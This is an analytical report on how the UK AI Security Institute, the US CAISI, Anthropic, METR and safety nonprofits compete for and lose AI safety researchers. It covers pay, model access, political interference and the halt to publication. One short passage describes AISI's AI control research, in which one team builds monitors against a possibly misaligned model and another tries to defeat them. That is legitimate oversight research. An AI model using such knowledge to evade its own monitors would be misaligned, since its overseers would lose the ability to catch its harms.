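Within days of his arrival, AISI asked him to help get the technical details right in the wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024. He also worked on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. At first he spent about 80% of his advising time on safety cases and the rest on broader questions. By the end the proportions had reversed, and he was advising most of AISI's research teams.

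In *Reflections on AISI*, written after AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, Irving says he made an important mistake in thinking, when he left DeepMind, that he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He believed then that most of the research he wanted to do fitted better inside a lab, which has more computing power and fuller access to the newest models.

Irving now calls this "a bad take". Some research is easiest to do inside a company, such as work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) or complete access to a frontier model's internals. But he thinks lab staff easily come to see this as the research that matters most. Company culture and some groupthink narrow their choices further. As a result, the labs' safety teams pursue a fairly small range of strategies that may not be enough.

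AISI's research on AI control shows that people outside the labs could do useful work on a safety problem before the companies had a defence to test. AI control is the study of how to stop a model from causing harm even if it isn't aligned. When AISI began this research, no developer had such defences in place, so its researchers had to simulate them, with one team building a defence and another trying to break it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind, though Irving doesn't claim that AISI's research led to them.

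Anca Dragan, the Berkeley professor, joined DeepMind for its data and computing power. Her choice is consistent with Irving's account, since both accept that some safety research needs a lab's resources. The main question is how much of the important research needs them, and Irving thinks it is less than lab staff assume. He has worked both inside and outside the labs, which gives his view some weight, but he is also starting an independent research organisation, so he has a reason to think that such organisations matter.

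AISI needs a new chief scientist because Irving is moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He will then start a nonprofit for alignment research. He will keep advising AISI, and he invited experienced research directors to apply for his job.

AISI loses a full-time leader in the kind of post that is hardest to fill. Irving was returning to the region where the leading American labs have their headquarters, but he still chose a nonprofit rather than a lab, so higher pay would probably not have kept him in London. AISI may lose more staff later, because a new alignment group has to recruit from the same small pool, and Irving's AISI colleagues are obvious candidates.

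### Access to unreleased models

AISI promises recruits early access to frontier models but can't guarantee it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models. It relies on their goodwill, and changing that would take legislation.

AISI received Mythos for testing in April 2026. But on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before foreign partners received the models.

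Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. The company said that only certain US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. OpenAI declined to comment. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

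The White House then reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cited a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again share models with AISI before release.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the interruption lasted 17 days, which is also the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. AISI must have gone without Anthropic's newest model for more than 17 days, because Anthropic was already withholding it when Politico published its story.

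The episode also suggests that AISI depends on more than the labs' goodwill. Anthropic said it wanted to share the model more widely, but the US government had asked it not to. A British law requiring access might not have helped, since the companies would then have faced conflicting demands from the two governments. The reversal removed the US objection but doesn't oblige the companies to share anything.

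The 17-day interruption was about 2% of a 24-month appointment. AISI could also continue a lot of its work without unreleased models, including its alignment research and Inspect, its free software for testing models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect. There is no public evidence that anyone resigned or turned down a job because of the interruption.

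The longer-term effect on recruitment could be larger. A researcher choosing between AISI and a lab now knows that a decision in Washington could remove much of the testing work in the middle of a contract. Staff at an American lab don't face that risk with their own company's models. The risk is most likely to deter researchers who want to find dangerous abilities in new models, which is the work AISI needs them to do.

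AISI can also offer researchers influence over government that doesn't depend on the labs. In its research advert, it promises direct lines to the Prime Minister's office, and recent events support that claim. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026 (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day, he read from the letter to MPs and said he would publish it that afternoon, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Few researchers at labs or universities can expect a prime minister to read out their assessment so quickly.

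### Workload

The first passage Burnham read warned that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. Faster development means more work for AISI's testers. The companies decide when to release their models, so AISI has little control over when its testers are busiest.

Several AISI employees had taken leave or received professional counselling because of mental health difficulties, according to a Financial Times report of 22 September summarised by South Korea's Electronic Times (2026). Four people familiar with the matter said the causes included intense testing before new models came out and the speed at which AI was improving and spreading.

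The report gives no exact number, so it is unclear how much testing AISI lost, but in a workforce of about 100, even five people on leave would be noticeable. The strain doesn't necessarily push people towards the labs, because the article describes similar anxiety among the researchers who build AI, and someone worn out by the subject may leave the field instead.

In an August 2026 advert for a programme manager, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said its cyber and autonomous systems team would have to work faster over the next year, run more complex evaluations and deal more closely with the major labs. Hiring can ease this pressure only slowly because experienced supervisors are scarce.

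Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff AISI's "most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them. They suggest that less emphasis on testing models before release would free up capacity. It probably would, but early access to models is one of the main things that attracts researchers to AISI. Although less testing would make the job less tiring, many of the people AISI wants would find it less interesting.

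### Where leavers go

There seems to be no public record of where AISI's staff go when they leave. DSIT, AISI's parent department, publishes the closest substitute, a list of the outside jobs its senior officials take after leaving. The list covers roughly the top two grades below director general and special advisers at the same level. DSIT recorded six such people in 2025, and DSIT (2026) includes a further AI official who left in March 2026. None of the seven had an AISI job title.

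| Former role | Left | New employer | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy director, AI international policy | February 2025 | Anthropic | Frontier lab |
| Head of AI engineering | December 2025 | Anthropic | Frontier lab |
| Director, AI opportunities and policy | June 2025 | Nscale | AI data centre company |
| Head of AI incubation | March 2026 | Tony Blair Institute | Nonprofit |
| Deputy director, strategic engagement | September 2025 | One Small Thing | Nonprofit |
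| Deputy director, strategy | May 2025 | Universities UK | Association of universities |
| Government chief technology officer | December 2025 | Self-employed consultant | Other |

Two of the seven went to a frontier lab, two to nonprofits and none to a university research post. Three of the four who had worked on AI joined AI companies. This suggests that DSIT's AI teams are losing some staff to AI companies, although the sample is tiny and excludes junior staff.

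DSIT decides what conditions to attach to these moves, and it set very different ones for the two people who joined Anthropic. James Lowe, the head of AI engineering, started there the day after leaving. DSIT told Lowe not to use privileged information and to check the rules before taking any other job in the next two years, but imposed no waiting period or lobbying ban.

Daisy McGregor, who had worked on international AI policy, joined Anthropic's external affairs team 18 days after leaving government. DSIT barred McGregor from dealing with the government for three months and from lobbying for Anthropic's particular benefit for a year, but allowed work on a cooperation agreement that the government had recently signed with Anthropic. DSIT was in an awkward position because it needed Anthropic's cooperation under that agreement while deciding how strictly to limit an official who was joining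 the company.

The ban on using privileged information would matter even more for someone leaving AISI. Its testers may know the weaknesses of several companies' unreleased models, and they know how AISI looks for those weaknesses. A lab that hired one could learn about its rivals and the tests its own next model will face. Such a ban is hard to enforce because nobody can easily check what a former tester tells new colleagues.

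Public information about where people go after leaving AISI is limited to individual cases, which are too few to show whether nonprofits or labs are the more common destination. Irving is going to a nonprofit. OpenAI has dismissed people who had previously worked at AISI, so some staff have evidently gone to a lab.

This evidence suggests that people are moving in and out of AISI, with no general drain of staff. It has hired faster than it has lost people, senior researchers have joined it from labs, and the best-known person to leave is not going back to one. AISI could still be losing its most experienced staff while its headcount rises, since two newcomers don't replace a chief scientist. The 15 appointments on the Commission's 2025 list end mostly between spring and autumn 2027, and where those people go next should provide better evidence. If most of them join labs, the government will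 have been training the labs' future staff. If they go to METR, Apollo Research or groups like Irving's, AISI will lose them, but the public will still have independent researchers who can test the companies' models.

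## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, was also founded in late 2023 and at first recruited from similar places. Unlike AISI, it has stayed tiny. By autumn 2026 it had no permanent director, and none of its teams was hiring. Frontier labs can outbid it, as they do AISI, but US government decisions caused most of its documented troubles.

### The founding team and the 2025 dismissals

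The Biden administration created CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement research. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, had worked on economic policy at the White House. Experience at a frontier lab did not rule out a senior post at the institute in 2024. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, had led alignment research at OpenAI and then founded the nonprofit that METR grew out of. Other early leaders came from Stanford and the University of Southern California.

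Kelly announced her departure in early February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office, and later joined Anthropic to lead a team that promotes socially useful applications of its models. Her move is an example of the revolving door, in which people move between an industry and the body that oversees it. Anthropic gained someone who knew how the government's testers worked. The institute probably lost little, because Trump had already rescinded Biden's executive order on AI safety and a director from Biden's White House was unlikely to stay long.

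Two weeks after Kelly's announcement, the institute faced a much larger loss. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) described reports that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts would target probationary staff, and probation typically lasts a year from the start of a federal job. The plan covered about 15% of NIST but most of the AI institute, because few people there had been in their jobs for a year.

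The plan also put earlier recruits at risk. According to *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025), Biden's "AI Talent Surge" had brought about 250 AI specialists into the federal government by October 2024, and the government planned to hire more than 500 between September 2024 and September 2025. Anyone NIST had hired through the surge in the twelve months before February would typically still have been on probation.

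The 497 threatened staff Frazier counts were all of NIST's probationary employees, including people who ran a subsidy programme for semiconductor factories. The AI institute's staff were a small part of the total. Frazier overstates the loss by calling the threatened staff a substantial share of the country's AI talent, based on a comparison with the 205 people who received AI doctorates in 2022.

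NIST dismissed dozens of probationary staff that spring, not hundreds, and the AI institute survived. There seems to be no public count of how many of the institute's own staff lost their jobs. The threat alone may still have done some harm. Frazier expected AI experts to hesitate to work for a government that offered so little job security. A researcher who joins Britain's AISI on a 24-month contract at least knows roughly when the job will end, while an American recruit in February 2025 could not count on keeping the job for a year.

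In June 2025 the administration gave the institute its present mission and removed "safety" from its name. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". NIST was also short of permanent leaders. *NIST Announcements* (Burkhardt, 2025), a set of slides from that month, presented the change alongside seven leadership appointments, six of them acting. Craig Burkhardt, NIST's director, was also acting.

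The new mission put more weight on American competitiveness. A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed CAISI's aims as spreading AI through the economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, and protecting American systems and their users. Some safety researchers would find these aims less attractive than the old ones. The daily work changed less than the list suggests, since CAISI still tested whether models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

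### Burns, Fall and Raman

| Head | In post | Earlier work | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | 2024 to February 2025 | White House economic policy | Left, later joined Anthropic |
| Collin Burns | April 2026, reportedly for four days | OpenAI and Anthropic | Commerce Department chose someone else |
| Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | Energy Department and MITRE, a research nonprofit | Resigned |
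| Arvind Raman (acting) | Since July 2026 | Dean of engineering at Purdue University | Also directs NIST |

Collin Burns was the kind of alignment researcher that employers in the field want. At OpenAI he led a 2023 study of whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. He then worked at Anthropic.

Accounts of what happened next differ. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, cites a Washington Post report that the administration asked him to resign once the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic. The Commerce Department told Mitchell (2026), for the conservative Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic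 Researcher*, that Burns was still completing new-employee paperwork and checks when it selected Fall. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

These accounts conflict on whether Burns had actually started as director, but not necessarily on why he left. The department gave no reason for changing its mind, so its statement is compatible with the Post's explanation. The timing also makes an unrelated reason seem unlikely. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk to national security, and the department dropped Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, during that dispute. Still, the Post's explanation relies on unnamed sources, and nobody in government has publicly confirmed it.

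The claim that the White House "realised" where Burns had worked is odd, because anyone could have looked it up. More likely, the Commerce Department knew and did not mind, but someone at the White House did when they found out. Control of CAISI was shifting at the time. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information, in about April Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI: Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

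Fall had no such ties. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. He resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* that the appointment had always been temporary. The department's April announcement did not suggest this. It praised Fall for the leadership needed to keep America first in evaluating frontier models, which is odd praise for a temporary appointee. But Raman had already spent several weeks reviewing candidates when Fall resigned, so the department was evidently looking for a successor before he left.

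Raman had become director of NIST only on 30 June (NIST, 2026) and took over CAISI as acting head within weeks. The department expected to name a permanent CAISI director "in the coming weeks" but had not done so more than three months later, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. An acting head who also runs an agency of more than 3,000 people has limited time for an office this small. Senior candidates may hesitate to join before they know who will set its priorities.

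### The bind for people who have worked at labs

The Burns case matters beyond one appointment because much of the relevant experience comes from frontier labs. By the broad count of safety staff, four labs employ nearly half of the field, and some of the rest, including Irving and Christiano, used to work at labs. A government that rules out anyone who has worked at a lab therefore loses well over half of the candidates. The share is probably higher among senior people, because for years the labs were almost the only places where a researcher could study the largest models closely.

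Concerns about a former Anthropic employee leading CAISI are reasonable, because the director oversees tests of models from Anthropic and its competitors. A former employee may hold shares in Anthropic, have friends on the team whose models are being tested, or agree with the company about which risks matter. Companies give CAISI their models voluntarily, so OpenAI or Google might share less if they distrusted its director.

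Governments can manage such conflicts of interest without excluding the person. An official can sell the shares, as Hogarth did at AISI, or stay out of decisions about a former employer. These remedies would have been awkward for Burns, since a director who stayed out of every decision on Anthropic would miss a large part of the job, but the Commerce Department presumably considered them adequate when it chose him.

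The reported objection to Burns also looks more political than a concern about conflicts of interest. Burns had worked at two labs that CAISI tests, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the reports mention only Anthropic as a problem. A conflict-of-interest rule would cover both, although it might reasonably be stricter about the more recent employer. If candidates can be rejected because of the administration's disputes with companies, they can't know in advance which employer will count against them. In April 2026 the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model even as Burns lost the CAISI job.

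This kind of vetting could deter many more people than it removes. A lab researcher who resigns to enter government usually gives up unvested shares and may have to move to Washington. If the offer can fall through within a week, the researcher risks ending up with neither job. Researchers with the best lab careers have the most to lose. There is no evidence so far that the administration applies the same test to CAISI's ordinary technical staff, but an applicant from Anthropic might reasonably wonder whether it does.

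Choosing people like Fall avoids the problem at the top. A director mainly manages, deals with other agencies and defends a budget, and someone from a national laboratory or a research nonprofit may do that better than an alignment researcher. This approach works less well for the staff below. Someone at CAISI has to judge whether a model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because the tester set up the test badly, and people learn to make that judgement mostly by working closely with frontier models.

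### Size, money and hiring

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget according to ABC News. Its headcount isn't public. The September 2025 list of safety organisations put it at about 10, which now looks low because NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes six teams, and 10 people would be fewer than two per team. The teams work on AI agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships, with offices in Washington and San Francisco. The page also mentions 17 major assignments from the administration's AI Action Plan, so even with 30 staff CAISI would have more than one assignment for every two people.

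In 2026 the administration renamed CAISI again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. The new name explains the double S in the page's title.

In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited software engineers, AI researchers, biologists and cyber experts to get in touch about ordinary federal employment, guest researcher arrangements or collaborations with nonprofits. The last two let a small agency use a visiting expert's skills without funding or filling a permanent post. They also allow shorter commitments, like the "tours of duty" at AISI.

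By 30 September 2026, the careers page listed all six teams as "not hiring at this time". One small route remained, a research associateship that the National Academies run for NIST, with application rounds in February and August. The page does not explain why hiring stopped. CAISI may have run out of money, or been waiting for a director or for the White House to decide its future. Even when it does hire, it employs only US citizens, which excludes many researchers at American universities and labs.

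The timing was poor because, less than a week earlier, Politico had reported that the White House wanted US agencies to test new models before AISI received them. Other agencies were to share that work, but CAISI has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before release. While the request stood, British testers had to wait partly on CAISI, which wasn't adding staff.

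The administration also planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI are made. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally. Officially, CAISI still reports to the director of NIST.

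If the three keep doing the same work, the country loses no testing capacity. They may achieve more, because some observers think being close to the president could bring CAISI prominence and money. Independence is the greater concern. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute findings that the technology industry disliked. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble noticing if it did, because CAISI no longer publishes.

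### The end of publication

CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the unit. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 26 June to reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing test results. His letter to Kratsios and Cairncross (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) discusses the reported instruction alongside an executive order of 2 June. That order directed the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share these assessments with developers and researchers.

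Secrecy has a real justification here, because a detailed report on how well a model finds security flaws could help an attacker choose a tool. Budd accepted the security concerns and asked only that CAISI keep its role and publish "to the extent possible". He pointed out that its reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models, and that outside researchers build on published findings. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and by November CAISI had not resumed them.

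The instruction made recruitment harder by removing the chance to publish, one of the few things a government institute can offer that money doesn't easily replace. Industry research jobs that allow publication pay roughly 20% less than those that don't. If the same discount applied at CAISI, a job that stopped allowing publication would have to pay about 25% more to remain as attractive. Some testers would accept that loss in exchange for access to classified information. But CAISI can't easily raise its pay that much, and it made the change after people had already accepted jobs there.

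Publication also affects staff's later job prospects. Hiring managers in AI safety rely heavily on work they have seen for themselves, and a tester who has spent two years writing secret reports has little to show them. Secrecy could make CAISI's staff harder for labs to poach, since companies use published papers to find recruits. But better retention is not worth it if able applicants foresee the harm to their careers and go elsewhere.

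### How much of the loss is due to pay

Lab pay certainly reduces the government's supply of experts. Lynne Parker, who worked on AI policy in the first Trump administration, warned of a shortage and said that many experts had gone to private labs for much higher wages. She was describing the federal government as a whole. The Associated Press mentions departures from CAISI but does not say how many people left or where they went. Kelly's move to Anthropic is weak evidence about technical staff, since she was a policy official whose side had lost an election.

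There is stronger evidence that other things matter more than pay. Burns had worked at two of the best-paying employers in the field and was willing to take a government salary, so pay did not keep him out. As long as CAISI has no vacancies, doubling its salaries would bring in nobody new, although it might persuade existing staff to stay. Its budget limits how many people it can employ at any salary, and the threatened dismissals of 2025 made jobs there look less secure.

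OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which would let it grow. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants Congress to make CAISI a permanent unit of NIST, which would protect it from abolition by a future administration. Neither step would have saved Burns's appointment. To avoid losing another appointee that way, the White House would have to decide which past employers it will accept before making an offer, and keep to that decision when relations with a company worsen.

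AISI has the staff to study new models but no guarantee of receiving them. CAISI has roughly the opposite problem, since the leading American companies offer it their most capable models before release but it is short of staff. Trump's voluntary safety pact of September 2026 calls for "tremendous self-policing" by those companies but does not specify who will check it. CAISI would be an obvious candidate, but it would need more people.

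## Anthropic, METR and the supply of experienced safety researchers

Decisions in Washington explain most of CAISI's staff shortage, but nonprofits lose people mainly to other employers. Nonprofits rarely publish hiring figures, so some of the best evidence comes from an argument between people who know each other's staff by name. They argued in early 2026 on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, partly about whether METR or Anthropic had used up the field's supply of experienced people.

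The argument about staff was set off by a change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which describes the tests and safeguards the company thinks its models need as they become more capable. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing if its safeguards fell behind, although the company could always revise the policy. Version 3, released on 24 February, dropped that commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), and the argument developed in the comments.

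### How many people METR took

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the field had made a bad choice around 2023. He and others had wanted to press governments to slow AI development directly, but most people preferred if-then commitments, in which a company or government agrees in advance that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, particular protections must be in place or development must wait. The plan needed evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research to test for the ability. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka called the choice of if-then commitments the decision that most affected where the field's people went, and guessed that about 60% of talent and funding had followed it. He considered the effort a huge waste now that Anthropic had given up its own commitment.

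Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Habryka at length in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) and agrees that such commitments have failed. Others in the thread disputed the history. One commenter pointed out that interest in testing models came before if-then commitments and that testing has other uses. They also doubted that most people in AI safety had ever worked on testing or the commitments.

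METR's founder, Beth Barnes, objected to the claim about staff. She wrote that only two or three of METR's employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. She keeps track of this when hiring because she doesn't want to pull people away from other good work. She originally left out "full-time" and added it after admitting that her first version overstated the case.

Another commenter looked through METR's staff list and recognised about half the names as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years. The commenter named 14 of them, including Barnes. Barnes replied name by name and added David Rein.

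Their descriptions of these 15 people mostly agree. Rein and Lawrence Chan clearly left technical safety work. Barnes, Daniel Filan and Thomas Kwa are borderline or uncertain. Six more had worked in grantmaking, policy or management, or had founded a programme. The other four were students or had held only short research posts. The answer is therefore two, five, 11 or 15, depending on who counts as experienced.

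A new hire's previous job is a poor guide to what the rest of the field lost. METR hired Nikola Jurkovic straight from an undergraduate degree, so no employer lost a researcher, but Jurkovic had already spent a year on safety projects and would probably have joined another safety group. By contrast, Barnes said that personal reasons, such as health or location, made other jobs difficult for more than one of the 15. Other groups therefore lost very little when METR hired them.

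Habryka replied that he had never meant only technical researchers. He thinks generalists, founders and good communicators are worth more to the field now than another technical researcher. That makes METR's share look larger, and he ranked METR and Apollo just behind the labs as places people had gone to work. But someone replied that AISI is much larger than either, and that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving probably employs more generalists than METR does. The point about AISI is right, since its technical staff alone outnumber METR's and Apollo's whole workforce by about two to one.

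People at METR are also still doing safety work, much of it public. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, a review of Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research, and free software for running tests at very large scale, which at least one government unit uses. Barnes describes METR's strategy as explaining the risks, not persuading anyone to act on them. Habryka would rather have more people persuading policymakers. They therefore disagree mostly about which work is more useful, and a regulator may need a researcher whom Habryka counts as wasted.

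### How many people Anthropic took

Barnes thought Anthropic had taken far more. From memory, she named 30 people there who had done technical safety work before joining. She expected to be wrong about roughly two of them, and guessed that there were about 30 more who were less certain or less typical cases.

| Who is counted | METR | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases of earlier technical safety work | 2 | about 30 |
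| Borderline and uncertain cases too | 5 | about 60 |
| Grantmakers, managers, policy staff and founders too | 11 | no count |
| Students and people from short research posts too | 15 | no count |

Anthropic took more than ten times as many people as METR on both of the counts available for Anthropic. Even if we credit METR with all 15 and Anthropic with only 60, the ratio is four to one. The true ratio on a broad count is probably higher, because Barnes listed only technical researchers, leaving out people such as Karnofsky.

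One commenter agreed that METR had done no significant harm to the supply of technical safety researchers, but thought Anthropic had done massive harm. The list only partly supports that. Barnes put 21 of the 30 under safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine under universities or nonprofits. One of the nine, Collin Burns, had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, so 22 and eight may be a better split. When Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, OpenAI lost a senior alignment researcher, but METR, AISI and the universities lost no one. Three of the 21 (Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah and Sam McCandlish) helped found Anthropic, so it did not really poach them.

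Universities and nonprofits therefore directly lost eight or nine of the 30 people. That is still serious for organisations this small, especially if they lose people who can supervise others. The split is approximate because Barnes recorded where people had gained their experience, not which job they held immediately before Anthropic. A few of the 21 may have spent time at a nonprofit in between.

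There may also be an indirect loss. A safety researcher who is unhappy at OpenAI can move to Anthropic and keep a lab's pay and computing power. Without that option, some would have joined a nonprofit or started one, as Barnes did. The number is unknown, but even a quarter of the 21 would be about five people and would increase the loss by more than half.

By Olson's count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together employ only about a fifth of AI safety staff. Some people in the field believe that Anthropic alone now has most of the field's talent, once people are weighted by skill. That could be true only if Anthropic's staff were several times as valuable as the average, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

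The commenter who blamed Anthropic thought Google DeepMind had done moderate harm, partly offset because many of its staff prefer to live in London. A Berkeley nonprofit loses nothing when DeepMind hires someone who won't move to California. But AISI is also in London, so DeepMind competes with it more directly for staff.

### Funders who joined Anthropic

Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith, two of the best-known writers on AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), later joined Anthropic. Neither is on Barnes's list.

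Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and helped run it until July 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. In 2024 he went to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to study which AI abilities could lead to a catastrophe and how to detect them early. He wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was no longer much involved in grantmaking. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, after he had left Open Philanthropy, so the move took nobody away from choosing grants.

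When Karnofsky joined Anthropic, the field lost an outside expert on company safety policies. In 2023 he had worked with METR to develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy (RSP), which they hoped many companies would adopt. At Anthropic, his main job became the company's own RSP. He argues that these policies work mostly because people inside the company take them seriously, so a well-written document is of little use without such people.

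One commenter complained that the discussion had ignored Karnofsky's financial interest in Anthropic through his marriage to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. That interest predates the job, and it would have complicated his judgements about Anthropic wherever he worked.

Joe Carlsmith's move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025 is better documented, because he set out the arguments against it himself in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He writes that he spent nearly seven years at the funder, eventually leading a team that investigated how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. The team published its reasoning so that people who didn't trust Open Philanthropy could check it. He moved to Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its model Claude should behave.

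He thought his background suited that work especially well. After years of writing about the labs from a distance, he also wanted to see how frontier development happens and to work with the people most likely to put alignment methods into practice. He wasn't sure he had made the right choice.

Carlsmith takes seriously the charge that Anthropic is "already sucking up too much of the AI safety community's talent". He mentions the risks of groupthink, of people becoming less willing to criticise Anthropic, and of the field relying so heavily on one organisation. He doesn't claim that the concentration is harmless. He answers that this particular job is notably better done at Anthropic, and that otherwise he is "biting the bullet". This defence works well for someone who writes Claude's guidelines, since only Anthropic can decide what those are, but it would be much weaker for a researcher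 who could run their experiments on an open model at a university.

Before starting, Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic on what he could publish. He needs approval to write about his work there, but can otherwise write freely if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the communications team informally updated on what he plans to write about AI. In the post announcing the move, he wrote that AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future and that no developer, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. Carlsmith already had a large readership and could negotiate these terms, which a new graduate probably couldn't.

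The move probably also raised Carlsmith's pay, though he didn't disclose either salary. A commenter on the post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. The commenter compared this with the roughly $184,000 that Open Philanthropy's fifth-highest earner made in 2023, but withdrew the comparison because that figure came from only the part of the organisation that files public accounts.

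METR has also hired from funders, so grantmakers lose people to independent evaluators as well as to labs. Ajeya Cotra came from Open Philanthropy, Kit Harris had spent seven years at Longview Philanthropy, and Jasmine Dhaliwal had been Open Philanthropy's chief of staff before working at an organisation that builds AI for science. Each departure makes it harder for a funder to judge proposals, but a grantmaker who joins METR rather than Anthropic can still criticise Anthropic without criticising their employer.

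### Where new researchers go

Most graduates of safety training programmes seem to stay in the field and work outside frontier labs. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked up 647 participants in nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI. Clay estimates that about 80% still work in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. About 4.5% (around 30 people) work at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

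Clay gives no figure for the labs' safety teams, but if more than half of the 80% of fellows working in safety are at nonprofits, fewer than 40% of all fellows can be doing safety work at labs, universities, governments and other companies combined. These estimates are rough because Clay found people through LinkedIn, extracted some of the data with AI tools and decided by eye who counted as working in safety. Several readers were surprised that the 80% figure was so high.

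The lab figures in a MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025 are too unreliable to show a drain, though they appear to show many more people going to labs. The results table lists between 50% and 100% of each group of alumni at a "frontier lab", but it also lists 94% of the most recent group at an AI safety organisation, so the categories must overlap almost completely. MATS's own summary is that 50–80% or more of respondents work at safety nonprofits or safety companies. The 123 respondents also chose to take part, and alumni with good jobs are more likely to do so.

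An earlier survey is dated but easier to interpret. In 2024, Richards reported on 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes, a little under half of all participants. Among these alumni, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one was working on making AI more capable.

The 29% matters for judging the labs' effect on junior staff. Some people research independently because they like it, but others because no organisation has room for them. Clay found that 11% of fellows moved to another fellowship, which also suggests that finding a first job is hard. MATS received about 2,200 applications for roughly 120 places in summer 2026. With this many applicants, a nonprofit that loses a junior candidate to Anthropic can usually hire another good one.

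A lab may add to the supply of experienced safety researchers in the long run. Its safety team gives beginners experienced colleagues, strong engineering training and access to models that outsiders can't study. If one of them moves to METR or AISI after three years, the outside organisation gets a trained researcher without having had to supervise a beginner. The benefit depends on people leaving, and valuable shares that vest over several years give them a good reason to stay.

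### From labs to nonprofits

Fewer people seem to move from labs to nonprofits than the other way, but some of those who do create jobs for many others. Barnes was an alignment researcher at OpenAI before founding METR, which grew out of the nonprofit of Christiano, who had also left OpenAI. METR now has about 30 people and tests OpenAI's models. Geoffrey Irving's planned alignment nonprofit could also create many jobs.

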